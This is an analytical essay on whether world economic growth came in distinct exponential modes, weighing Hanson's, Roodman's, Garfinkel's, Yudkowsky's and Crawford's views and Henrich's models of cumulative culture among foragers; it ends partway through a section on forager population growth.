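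Garfinkel concluded that the data leave the question open, so they do not establish Hanson's modes either. He leans towards a break at the Industrial Revolution, mostly for other reasons. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made negligible technical progress in the same period. If more people simply meant more inventions, the breakthrough should have come in China. Garfinkel attributes much of the earlier growth in Europe and China to wider markets and new crops, and Hanson's 58-year term might reflect that growth.

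The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's post, agreed that the data are poor but thought this removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for the year 1 would be enough to eliminate the apparent speed-up between then and 1500. But he argued that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are best, and that three plain exponentials fit that period very badly. He added that three exponentials need more adjustable numbers, and that people take them seriously only because they already think of history as a series of revolutions.

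The objection about the years after 1500 does not apply to Hanson's preferred version, which lets growth rise gradually. But this change adds another adjustable number and removes most of what distinguished his version from continuous acceleration in that period. The revolutions are harder to dismiss as a habit of thought, because historians have evidence about them that does not come from estimates of world output, such as when people domesticated wheat or built steam engines.

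### What would count as a test

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. A growth rate exactly proportional to size means *B* = 1, but growth is faster than exponential whenever *B* is above zero, so evidence against *B* = 1 may not be evidence against faster-than-exponential growth. Garfinkel agreed, and explained that he had started with *B* = 1 and only partly rewritten the document.

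Roodman's larger point was that a model of history is testable only if it states how its errors should behave, for instance that each is independent of the one before. Otherwise, anyone can attribute every gap between the curve and the data to chance, and, as Roodman put it, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline would fit. If a model assumes independent errors but the actual errors stay on one side of the curve for long stretches, the model is probably wrong. Roodman found that only Kremer, among earlier writers on the subject, had specified the errors properly.

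Hanson's fit does poorly by this standard. Hanson gives an average error but doesn't say what the errors should look like, so nobody can say how improbable they are. He observed that the main errors seemed to come from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Errors that persist for centuries are not independent, so the 54 data points contain much less information than 54 independent measurements would. Roodman's model fails the same kind of check, with its run of high values in the nineteenth century and low ones recently, but he stated the requirement in advance and could therefore report the failure.

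Roodman also objected that a sum of exponentials describes growth as a function of the date, without explaining why a faster mode appears when it does. Taken literally, the sum implies that the seeds of every economic revolution were already growing imperceptibly two million years ago. Hanson did mention in his paper that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which could explain the timing. Garfinkel pointed out that economists have built models with such thresholds. But the equations Hanson fitted don't include a threshold, so their close fit is not evidence for one.

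The disagreement had narrowed by the end. Roodman said he was open to the possibility that growth speeds up in episodes and that his model is too simple. Garfinkel said the evidence would be consistent with acceleration if accurate population data from 5000 BC to 1700, analyzed with a realistic treatment of chance, gave an estimate of *B* that was not significantly below 0.5. Nobody has data that accurate, and Garfinkel gives little weight to regressions on the existing data.

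Both sides also assume that growth is measured in percentages. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, instead rises by roughly equal amounts. Its percentage growth therefore falls gradually until the amounts become larger, which Philippon finds happened around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports a formal comparison across countries and periods that also favours equal amounts over equal percentages. These results support rare breaks but count against exponential growth between them, and they place three breaks where Hanson has one long transition. They do not settle whether world product grew exponentially between breaks, because it also depends on how fast population and capital grow.

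### How much depends on the answer

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had used the accelerating curve to argue that AI could bring explosive growth this century. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he considers what would follow if the curve were wrong. His best guess is that past data fit continuous acceleration reasonably but ambiguously, perhaps mixed with periods that look more like separate modes. If growth had come entirely in separate modes, he thinks his conclusions would still look about right, though the case for them would be somewhat weaker. Hanson's modes also point to the possibility of a much faster economy, and the theoretical argument that automated research could speed up growth does not depend on the shape of the ancient data.

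Karnofsky is right that neither account implies that today's growth rate is permanent, but the two differ on what would change it. In Roodman's model, a larger economy tends to grow faster because it is larger, and the slow growth of recent decades is the anomaly. In Hanson's, the economy grows at roughly the same rate, however large it becomes, until a different way of growing replaces the current one. Karnofsky sees no strong reason why these changes should follow a regular pattern in timing or speed, so each needs its own explanation.

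## What makes an era a distinct growth mode

To explain why growth sped up, a growth mode has to be defined by something other than faster growth. If a mode is whatever made the world economy grow faster, then saying that a new mode began around 1800 only repeats that growth rose around 1800. The theory could also never be proved wrong, because every lasting rise in growth would confirm it and no invention that left growth unchanged would count against it.

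The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2008, in a debate with Hanson on the blog they then shared. Hanson's *Friendliness Factors* (2008) had treated the origin of life, farming and industry as comparable events and drawn a lesson from them for the next great innovation. He defended such comparisons by arguing that the right way to group things depends on the purpose. A hammer and a mask with similar textures can be grouped together as wall decorations, but not as things to carry in a tool kit. Yudkowsky replied that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He compared two people who predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. One has seen other drinkers die, which is the kind of evidence a list of past speed-ups provides. The other knows how the poison acts on nerves and muscles,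 and could predict the death without having seen anyone drink it.

Hanson answered that his categories came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades. That is a reasonable defence of sorting eras by growth rate, but it doesn't identify what raised the rates. Hanson had acknowledged this gap earlier that year, when he called his history "largely agnostic" about the innovations behind the key changes. He has since proposed causes in several posts.

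### Improving the way people improve things

Meta-innovation is Hanson's term for an improvement in how people try out new ways of doing things and spread the better ones. It raises the rate of growth, not just the level of output. Suppose farmers whose economy doubles every 900 years adopt a plough that raises output by 10%. They gain about 124 years' worth of growth at once, then carry on at the old rate. If they instead find a way to double the pace of all improvement, their economy doubles every 450 years. After 900 years it is twice as large as it would have been, and after 1,800 years four times as large.

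Most ordinary innovations are small, but there are so many that together they produce steady growth, and even a famous one barely changes total world growth. Hanson thinks meta-innovation has come in a few huge lumps, and his 2022 post on Overcoming Bias lists four.

| Change | What grew afterwards | Doubling time | Rise in growth rate | Hanson's proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The largest animal brains | 30 million years | From zero | Reproduction spreads useful variations |
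| Culture | Human population | 250,000 years | 120-fold | People copy the better behaviour they observe |
| Farming | Human population | 1,000 years | 240-fold | Dense, settled populations link up through travel, trade and conquest |
| Industry | World product | 15 years | 60-fold | Distant experts share techniques |

According to Hanson's *The Growth Groove Game*, two tendencies roughly cancel out between these changes. People try the best-looking ideas first, which slows growth, but a more powerful society can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. An exact balance corresponds to *B* = 0 in Roodman's equation. Hanson doesn't explain why the balance should hold for thousands of years at a time.

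### Spreading ideas or having them

Hanson thinks all four changes improved the diffusion of innovations more than their creation. Diffusion alone can raise growth. For example, a hundred isolated villages might each discover one useful improvement a century. If they begin to copy one another, and no two make the same discovery, each village gains a hundred improvements a century instead of one, although nobody has become more inventive.

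An early form of the idea appears in Hanson's *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a reply to the claim that a creative class drives growth. Hanson argued that people constantly think of small changes as they work, far more than they can pursue, but lack good ways to pick out the most promising ones and pass them on to whoever can best act on them. "Diffusion" in his later thesis therefore covers selecting good ideas as well as spreading them.

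The thesis fits culture best. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson observed that a useful gene can hardly cross from one species to another. When early humans acquired better brains, chimpanzees could not adopt them, so the advance spread only as humans multiplied. A hunting technique, by contrast, can spread to a neighbouring band that watches and imitates.

The explanation for farming is less settled. Hanson has attributed its faster growth to at least three causes: people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place; settled populations joined into one network, as in the table; or the innovations were carried by domesticated species, so that a better seed could open up a whole territory while a better shoe helped only a little. All three could be true, but the first is about accumulating knowledge, and only the network explanation is mainly about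 channels for spreading it. Hanson says he understands the recent changes less well than the oldest ones. The claim that all four changes share a cause therefore rests mostly on the two oldest, and he doubts that it would fit an economy of computer-emulated brains, his best-known candidate for the next mode.

A reader of the 2022 post raised a deeper objection, that creation and diffusion are closely linked. Natural selection produces new variants through copying errors, then spreads those that do well. People who imitate one another also change what they copy and choose what to keep. The reader wanted to add a third kind of breakthrough, in coordination, with examples from many-celled bodies and ant colonies to states, markets and scientific communities.

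The objection is right about natural selection, which needs variation to produce new traits and reproduction to preserve and spread them. For human inventions, observers can often separate creation from diffusion, as with the breeding of hybrid maize and its later adoption in Iowa. But more copying gives each inventor more material to combine, so a change that began in diffusion would soon affect creation too. It would be hard to show that diffusion contributed more, so a definition of a growth mode shouldn't depend on it.

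### Matching causes to dates

Hanson considers some two dozen possible causes of human power, including fire, language, trade, property, marriage and machines. Each sounds plausible for some place and time, so he requires that a proposed cause either became prominent when growth changed or comes with a threshold that explains why it had little effect earlier. For example, the earliest known writing came too late to have started farming, and anyone who says writing led to industry must explain why it did so little for growth before 1800.

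Some of Hanson's own suggestions fit the rule poorly. Foragers at rich fishing grounds lived in dense, fairly settled communities long before farming, and long-distance trade is also older than farming. He concedes that density and settlement could explain the change only if something happened once they passed a certain level.

A network can produce such a threshold. Take a very large number of villages in which every pair is equally likely to trade. If the average village has 0.9 trading partners, the villages form small separate clusters, and an idea cannot spread beyond the cluster where it starts. At an average of 1.5 partners, a single cluster contains about 58% of all villages. A modest rise in contact can therefore greatly increase how far ideas spread. The model is crude, since real villages trade mostly with their neighbours, and Hanson offers no figures to show that early farmers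 crossed such a threshold when growth changed. But this version of his account can be tested, because archaeologists can trace the movement of obsidian or seashells without relying on estimates of population growth.

A good idea can go unused for centuries until the conditions that make it useful exist. Crawford's *Why progress was so slow, for so long* gives the example of the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636. Eighteenth-century inventors built machines that bruised the grain or fell apart, because threshing needs more precision than milling. Around 1800, a workman called Stevenson had reportedly built almost all the threshing machines in England. Threshers became common only in the mid-nineteenth century, when machine shops could make accurate parts and railways could deliver the finished machines. A medieval inventor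 would also have lacked investors, patents and advertising.

This history explains a delay well, but the missing conditions arrived one by one over several centuries, which suggests gradual acceleration more than a sudden change of mode. A defender of modes has to show that many such inventions were held up by the same missing condition, or that the last condition to arrive mattered far more than the rest.

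### Changes to the optimising process

Yudkowsky sorts changes by whether they alter the process that does the improving. He uses the term "optimisation process" for anything that finds rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones, as natural selection and human thought do. Natural selection works the same way after producing a better cat, by mutation, reproduction and selection. Sexual reproduction changed the process by letting selection recombine genes from different parents. Humans have invented sciences and tools, but their brains have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself would not be limited to a fixed structure, so Yudkowsky thinks past growth rates are a poor guide to its effects.

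Hanson's *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008) derives from this view a ranking that can be tested against history. A new dominant process, such as natural selection, culture or self-redesigning AI, should raise growth the most. Improvements within a process, such as cells, sex and science, should raise it less, and ordinary inventions that make other inventions possible should raise it least.

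Hanson first compared the ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record.

| Event | Billions of years ago |
|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 |
| Thread-like microbes | 3.5 |
| Single cells with a nucleus | 1.8 |
| Sexual reproduction in such cells | 1.1 |
| Many-celled animals | 0.6 |

By his count, perhaps two of these were improvements within a process, and none began a new one. The start of human culture is much less noticeable in the record. Hanson accepted that the fossils are too patchy for a strong test. A reader replied that humans are noticeable enough, since North America's large mammals disappeared around when people arrived.

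Hanson relied more on the three latest speed-ups, which look similar in size. If the ranking were right, the arrival of culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did. He also doubted the causes that the ranking implies, because scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without bringing industry. He thought the decisive change was the growth of networks of specialists, which needed a larger and denser economy than any before.

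The test's most important figure, the 120 for culture, compares the growth of the largest animal brains with the growth of the human population. These are different quantities, so the record cannot show that the arrival of culture was a change of about the same size as farming. The point about scientific thinking is stronger, because it depends on when and where such thinking appeared.

Yudkowsky replied that his view had never been that simple. Brains grew more sophisticated for hundreds of millions of years while evolution worked in much the same way. He attributes the speed of improvement at any time to three things: how good the nearby designs are, how many resources go into searching for them, and how efficiently the search uses those resources. Farming put more resources into the search. It left the brain unchanged and may even have left people worse fed, but it supported perhaps a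 hundred times as many of them on the same land, and its surpluses fed specialists.

He also thought that population size is a poor measure of improvement. A new kind of wolf might use 10% more energy and hunt 20% better. It would replace the old kind, but the same prey would then support fewer wolves. A better weapon could likewise spread among human societies without increasing world product.

Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change in the optimising process to speed up growth if past changes were not clearly connected with past speed-ups. Hanson eventually agreed that such changes probably matter more than average, and Yudkowsky accepted that ordinary inventions can have huge effects. Yudkowsky's reply protects his view from Hanson's test, but it also means the ranking alone cannot mark where one era ends and another begins. The breakdown into three causes is more useful,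 because historians could look for increases in the number of searchers or improvements in search methods without first consulting a growth curve.

### Ages defined by production

*AI can dramatically expand human agency*, a 2025 chapter by Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, distinguishes three ages by their basic modes of production: stone tools, farming and engines. Crawford counts a new machine tool as a small improvement and electric power as a large one, because electric power makes many other improvements possible. Only a few changes are fundamental enough to reorganise civilisation and begin a new age. These changes can also alter what limits production. Land was a limiting factor in the agricultural age, whereas labour and capital drove output in the industrial age.

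This definition avoids the circularity Yudkowsky complained of, because anyone can tell a farm from a factory without growth statistics. But the word "fundamental" brings back some of the difficulty, since Crawford doesn't say how one would have known in advance that engines would reorganise civilisation and electric power would not.

Unlike Hanson's modes, Crawford's ages don't require a constant growth rate. Crawford defines an age as a way of producing, and he believes that growth accelerates continuously over thousands of years. Richer societies spend more on research, and better transport creates larger markets, which pay for better transport. One could therefore accept all three of his ages and still reject Hanson's claim about separate exponential modes.

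Biologists also divide history in a way that doesn't depend on growth rates. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes the "major evolutionary transitions" of John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, in which small entities that once reproduced independently combine into a larger one that reproduces only as a whole. The entities divide the work between them, and new ways of storing and transmitting information arise. Antikythera counts the emergence of AI as such a transition. Whether or not that is correct, one can judge it before knowing how AI affects economic growth, and the judgement can't be used to determine that effect.

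### Four criteria

A useful definition of a growth mode needs both parts, a change in growth and a cause that one can recognise separately. The disputes above suggest four criteria:

1. The growth rate of the whole economy rises and stays higher.
2. People gain a new way to create, store, copy or apply knowledge.
3. Something explains why this way was impossible, or had little effect, earlier.
4. Someone who had never seen the growth figures could still identify the mechanism.

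The first criterion excludes temporary surges. A population can grow quickly for a century or two after a plague, or after settlers reach thinly occupied land, and then slow down. Hanson's modes each lasted for roughly seven to twenty doublings. That standard is demanding for the present mode, since industry has had time for only about a dozen doublings, and it means nobody could confidently recognise a new mode in its first years. The criterion sets no minimum size for the rise. Hanson's smallest is 60-fold, and there is no theoretical reason to treat that as the minimum, but a twofold rise would be undetectable given the errors in any data from before 1500.

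The second criterion does not specify whether creating or spreading knowledge matters more. It also covers knowledge embodied in a seed or a machine, which people can use without understanding it. Farming and engines can be seen as new sources of energy, but a new source of energy might raise output a great deal and then leave the growth rate unchanged. Farming and industry therefore meet the criterion only if they also changed how knowledge grew or spread.

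The last two criteria guard against explanations invented after the fact. "Better institutions" would fail the fourth criterion if historians judged institutions by the growth that followed them. The number of people who exchanged letters about crop rotation would pass, because historians can count the letters.

### Animal brains, language, cities and the years after 1870

Hanson has changed how he classifies animal brains. In 2008 he listed them as the first of four great transitions, followed by humans, farming and industry. In 2022 he put natural selection first and treated brain size only as a measure of how fast evolution was working. The later list is better. Brains were a new way to acquire and apply knowledge, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, what a cat learns during its life is lost when it dies. Nothing accumulates from one cat to the next except through genes. Growth in the size of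 the largest brain is also not economic growth. Animal brains were necessary for human culture, but the criteria give no reason to count them as a growth mode.

Language clearly meets the second and fourth criteria. It lets a hunter describe a technique to someone who has never seen it. It is harder to judge whether language began a separate growth mode, because its date is uncertain. If it developed along with the earliest human culture, it may be part of what made the foraging mode possible. Hanson thinks the key was the cultural transmission of behaviour and isn't sure that language was necessary. He also lists language among the advances that did not change the growth rate when they appeared. But if fully developed language came only some 50,000 years ago, as Roodman suggests it may have, the answer depends on which population estimates one accepts. Hanson's series shows no break at that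 point. Baker's estimates have population doubling every few thousand years in the late Ice Age, which would make language a candidate for a separate mode. The evidence is too thin to rule language out, so the question is best left open.

Cities brought specialists together and made it easier for them to learn from one another. It is also clear why cities did not appear earlier, because their inhabitants had to eat grain that other people grew. They therefore meet every criterion except perhaps the first. In Kremer's rough figures, the growth rate at most doubled when the first cities appeared, reaching only one doubling every 1,000 years, the normal rate for farming in Hanson's scheme. If Hanson is right that farming sped up growth by linking settled people into a network, cities are one of the main parts of the farming mode.

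The decades after 1870, which brought electric power, synthetic dyes, artificial fertiliser and the telephone, are the hardest to classify. Crawford treats electric power as a general-purpose technology within the industrial age, and the second criterion supports that, because electricity is something people learned to use, not a way of learning. But the way people made discoveries was also changing. According to the encyclopedia entry *Industrial Revolution, Second*, inventors at first only partly understood why many of the new techniques worked, and growing understanding during the period led to major improvements. DeLong, in an article for Financial Advisor, chooses 1870 as the turning point of economic history over other dates, including 1450 for the printing press and 1770 for the Industrial Revolution. He argues that the industrial research laboratory, the modern corporation and a fully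 global economy were in place by then.

A research laboratory is a new way to create knowledge. It arrived late because it needed large firms to pay for it and enough chemistry and physics to guide the work. Historians can identify it without growth figures. It meets the last three criteria at least as well as the cotton mill does.

The problem is the size of the speed-up. Crawford calculates that world output grew by 1.5% a year from 1820 to 1950 and by 3.7% a year from 1950 to 2023. The first period runs from well before 1870 to well after it, so the figures cannot be used to date the rise, but they suggest that the growth rate increased two or three times over. DeLong estimates how long humanity's technological capability, rather than its output, took to double.

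| Period | Doubling time | Rise in growth rate from the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1500 | 2,000 years | |
| 1500–1770 | 500 years | 4-fold |
| 1770–1870 | 150 years | 3.3-fold |
| Since 1870 | 35 years | 4.3-fold |

If the last rise is enough to begin a new mode, the case for the other two is almost as strong. There would then be three new modes in under four centuries, each only three or four times as fast as the one before, and the first would have lasted for about half a doubling. This sequence would be hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration. Hanson avoids this problem by treating the whole period as one long transition into industry, with the laboratory as a late part of it. This reading is coherent, but it means the industrial mode had no single founding mechanism that was complete by 1800.

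## Cultural learning as the growth engine of the foraging era

Hanson attributes growth in the foraging era to people copying the better behaviour they see around them. Copying alone cannot explain it, because many animals learn from one another without improving on what their ancestors did. Humans have cumulative culture, which means they improve on what they learn from earlier generations and pass it on, until it exceeds anything one person could invent. This could have driven the growth in forager numbers only if it was at work for most of the era and raised the number of people the land could feed, and neither condition is certain.

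### How imperfect copying can improve a skill

European explorers stranded in Australia, the Amazon or the Arctic often froze, starved or poisoned themselves in places where a local adolescent could have survived. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation*, uses these cases to show that intelligence achieves little without inherited knowledge. Even making fire is hard to work out alone, and some isolated foraging peoples lost the skill entirely.

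Such knowledge can grow without anyone making a great discovery. A young hunter usually chooses to learn from someone skilled, successful or respected. Copying is imperfect, so most learners end up worse than the person they copied, but a few end up better through luck, error or experiment. The next generation copies those few, and their improvements become common practice. A small group may have no learner who ends up better. The skill then declines, because the best person in the new generation is worse than the best in the old one.

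Learners also benefit from copying steps they do not understand. In experiments that Henrich describes, human children copied movements that looked unnecessary, while most chimpanzees left them out. Leaving them out is quicker, but an arrow maker who skips a step because its purpose is unclear may ruin the arrow.

### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, expresses this process as a formula. Each of *N* people has a level of skill *z*, such as how straight an arrow they can make, and every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. The learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the upper side. The most likely result is lower than the most skilled person's level by an amount *α*, and *β* measures how widely the results vary.

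With this distribution, the best of *N* people is on average *β* ln *N* above the mean, which is the gain from copying the best person instead of an average one. Learners then fall short of the best by *α* − *βε* on average, where *ε* is a constant of about 0.577. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

Δ*z̄* = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

Skill holds steady when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when ln *N* = *α*/*β* − *ε*. The critical number of learners is therefore:

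*N** = e^(*α*/*β* − *ε*)

If *α*/*β* is 7, the exponent is 6.423 and *N** is about 616. A group with fewer learners gradually loses the skill, and a larger group improves it. The table applies the formula to easier and harder skills and expresses changes in units of *β*.

| Difficulty (*α*/*β*) | Learners needed | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
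| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800, the two easier skills keep improving, but more slowly, and the skill with a ratio of 8 starts to decline, even though nobody has become less intelligent. These ratios are only illustrations. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would estimate *α* and *β* for real tools.

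The model supplies the kind of threshold that Hanson's theory requires, since a group slightly too small loses a skill that a slightly larger one improves. Far above the threshold, group size matters much less. A tenfold increase in learners adds 2.3*β* to each generation's progress, whether the group grows from 1,000 to 10,000 or from a million to ten million. The model keeps *N* fixed and measures skill on an arbitrary scale, so it cannot predict how fast a population grows.

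### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania's small toolkit. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmania had about 4,000 people and a toolkit of some 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. Henrich estimated that a typical skill had 800 to 1,000 learners in Tasmania, because men and women did different work, and children and old people were unlikely to take up new techniques.

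The archaeological record suggests decline. The Rocky Cape site had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappeared. Over the same period, stone tools became slightly finer, as the model predicts for easier skills.

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians' simple tools were an adaptation to a cold, wet coast. Henrich replies by comparing the Tasmanians with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who also hunted seals and birds in a similar or harsher climate. The Fuegians had bows, harpoons, nets and sewn clothing, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with peoples further north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people with little outside contact, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among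 23 foraging groups. They lived on two hot, tropical islands, so cold cannot be the common cause.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute the core of the Tasmanian case in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up. A bone point is easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets and built bark canoes, which are harder to make. If isolation had destroyed the hardest skills first, the bone points should have outlasted the canoes.

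The objection is strong. Henrich had allowed that the Tasmanians might never have had some of the missing tools. An isolated people would also miss out on its neighbours' inventions, which could explain the gap with Australia, but that is a different process from losing a skill because there are too few people to copy. In a later reply, Henrich and several co-authors left the details of the Tasmanian case for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it.

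### Density and contact between bands

Foragers usually live in small bands, so *N* depends on how many bands exchange people and techniques. *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) extended the model to many groups linked by migration. In the simulations, children first learned from a parent and could then learn from a more skilled adult. All groups started at the same skill level, and each simulation ran for 100 generations.

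Once there were more than about 50 groups, adding more made little difference to skill levels, which depended instead on how densely the groups were packed and how far people moved between them. In one version of the simulation, half of the world was ten times as dense as the other half, and the denser half stayed more skilled even though people could cross the boundary.

The three researchers then compared the model with the archaeological record. Art, ornaments, bone tools and better hunting gear became common in Europe about 45,000 years ago, when genetic estimates put its breeding population at about 2,900. Sub-Saharan Africa would have reached the same density about 101,000 years ago, not long before similar objects appeared there, on and off, between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago. The match is poor elsewhere. Southern Asia would have reached that density about 52,000 years ago, but the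 first evidence of such objects there is about 30,000 years old. Northern and central Asia would have reached it about 40,000 years ago, but the first complete set of these objects there is about 22,000 years old.

The European figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% range from 280 to 15,900 people, so even the African match is loose. Many of the African objects disappeared between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, when the same genetic data show no fall in population. Powell and colleagues suggest that the method may not detect short crashes. Vaesen and colleagues cite newer genetic estimates that the African objects appeared while the population was shrinking and the European ones when it was at a historic low.

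Another of Henrich's models, in *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation*, compares contact with inventiveness. Each generation must learn a technique afresh. Suppose that one person in a thousand invents it, and that the rest have a one-in-five chance of learning it from each person they observe who knows it. If everyone observes four people, the share who know the technique settles at about 0.5%. Making people ten times as inventive raises the share to just under 5%, but letting them observe eight people instead raises it to about 70%.

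Contact between populations can also produce new inventions. In the simulations in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, populations that had developed separately combined their techniques when they met and produced new ones. Some of these raised the number of people the land could support, and the larger populations then sustained more techniques. Henrich's 2004 formula leaves out this feedback from culture to population growth.

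### The dispute over population size

Much of the argument is about whether real people learn as the models assume. Vaesen and colleagues point to field studies in which children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, a larger population did not raise skill if everyone copied a parent or the most common behaviour. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that the original paper had already covered copying from parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and otherwise copy a parent, the right-hand side of the formula is multiplied by *p*. Change is slower, but the critical population is the same unless *p* is zero. They also argue that the field studies show people learning first from parents and later from anyone who does better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from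 great hunters. This reply succeeds because the critics' result requires that nobody seeks out a better teacher.

The models' results also depend on how they define complexity. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) simulated techniques whose parts depend on one another, so that improving one step may spoil another. They compared populations of 10 and 500 over 100 generations. The larger population did better with simple techniques but lost its consistent advantage with highly interdependent ones, because small copying errors did so much damage that later generations could not build on earlier success.

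Laboratory experiments support the basic mechanism. Henrich and colleagues cite work by Maxime Derex and others in which volunteers learned unfamiliar tasks in groups of different sizes. Group size and contact affected how much skill accumulated, and some experiments reproduced the loss of skill in small groups. These experiments show that group size can matter when people can see who is doing well, but they cannot show how often a shortage of teachers held foragers back.

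Comparisons of real societies are less favourable. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, and only two found support for population size. In one of these, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten groups of fisher-farmers in Oceania and found more complex toolkits in larger populations. Neither of the two studies accounted for specialisation. Larger societies have more full-time craftsmen, who improve through practice, so they may have better tools even if having more people to copy makes no difference.

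The results also differ between food producers and foragers. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that population size predicted both the number and the complexity of tools in 40 farming and herding groups. Among foragers, according to *Expanding the causal menu*, the risk of food shortages predicts toolkits better than population size does. Foragers who may starve if a hunt fails have good reason to make elaborate weapons.

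Henrich and colleagues object that these tests used census figures, while the theory concerns the number of people who share information. A band of 30 may belong to a network of thousands, and the Hadza of Tanzania and the Ache of Paraguay learn from people well beyond their own band. This could explain why census size predicts so little among foragers, but it also makes the theory difficult to test until researchers measure contacts directly. For now, the evidence that foragers accumulated knowledge is much better than the evidence that their numbers determined how fast they did so.

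### When accumulation began

Chimpanzees and inexperienced people can make simple stone tools without inherited knowledge. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the past 3.3 million years, using these simple tools as a baseline. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges of these counts.

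| Period | Steps in making a tool |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1–6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

The clear break comes about 600,000 years ago, before modern humans existed. Knowledge probably began accumulating earlier, because people could have learned things about plants, animals or wooden tools that left no trace. Stone tools also show signs of earlier progress. Emory University (2021) reports that making a handaxe, a tool type that dates back about 1.8 million years, is roughly twice as complex as striking off a simple flake.

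Tools could also persist for a very long time without improving much. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined 91 African sites with Oldowan tools, the earliest widespread kind. They found no gap in the dates long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make them. Combined with earlier work, their results give a continuous record from 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago. Toolmakers most likely learned the technique from others, though it is simple enough that they might have repeatedly lost and reinvented it. Either way, the continuity is not evidence of cumulative improvement.

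*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key 2026) describes new techniques building up gradually during the age of handaxes. People were regularly making bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, planning the shape of large flakes by about 900,000 years ago, and certainly using fire by 780,000 years ago. *The acheulean handaxe* questions whether culture fully explains handaxes, because tools began to change so much faster after handaxes disappeared 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. If the same kind of learning produced both handaxes and the tools that followed, something else must have caused the acceleration.

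Better teaching may be one reason knowledge came to spread more effectively. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human lineage*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) judged what kind of teaching 103 Stone Age practices would have needed to survive. They conclude that people could explain techniques openly, perhaps with gestures and words, by at least 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. These conclusions rest on present-day researchers' judgements of how hard old skills were to learn, but the earlier date agrees with the evidence from stone tools, and the later period suggests a further improvement in how knowledge spread.

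If cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago, it does not fit a single, steady growth mode that began two million years ago. At one doubling every 230,000 years, about six of the era's eight or nine doublings would have come before clear evidence of cumulative culture. Simpler social learning might explain some of that early growth, as might the spread of *Homo erectus* into Eurasia about 1.8 million years ago, but either explanation would mean that more than one mechanism drove growth during the era. Hanson could instead start the mode 600,000 years ago, but that would leave only two or three doublings, too few to show that growth was steady.

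### Whether culture set the growth rate

Forager populations can grow thousands of times faster than Hanson's average. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, compared censuses of recent foragers with estimates from radiocarbon dates, which rest on the assumption that more people leave more datable remains. The table shows these rates alongside Hanson's average, with a doubling time for each.

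| Population | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's foraging average | 0.0003% | 230,000 years |
| Wyoming and Colorado, 13,000–6,000 years ago | 0.04% | 1,700 years |
| Big Horn Basin, Wyoming, fastest period | 0.31% | 220 years |
| Dobe !Kung, southern Africa | 0.26% | 270 years |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 1.6% | 43 years |
| Ache, Paraguay, 1930–1970 | 2% | 35 years |

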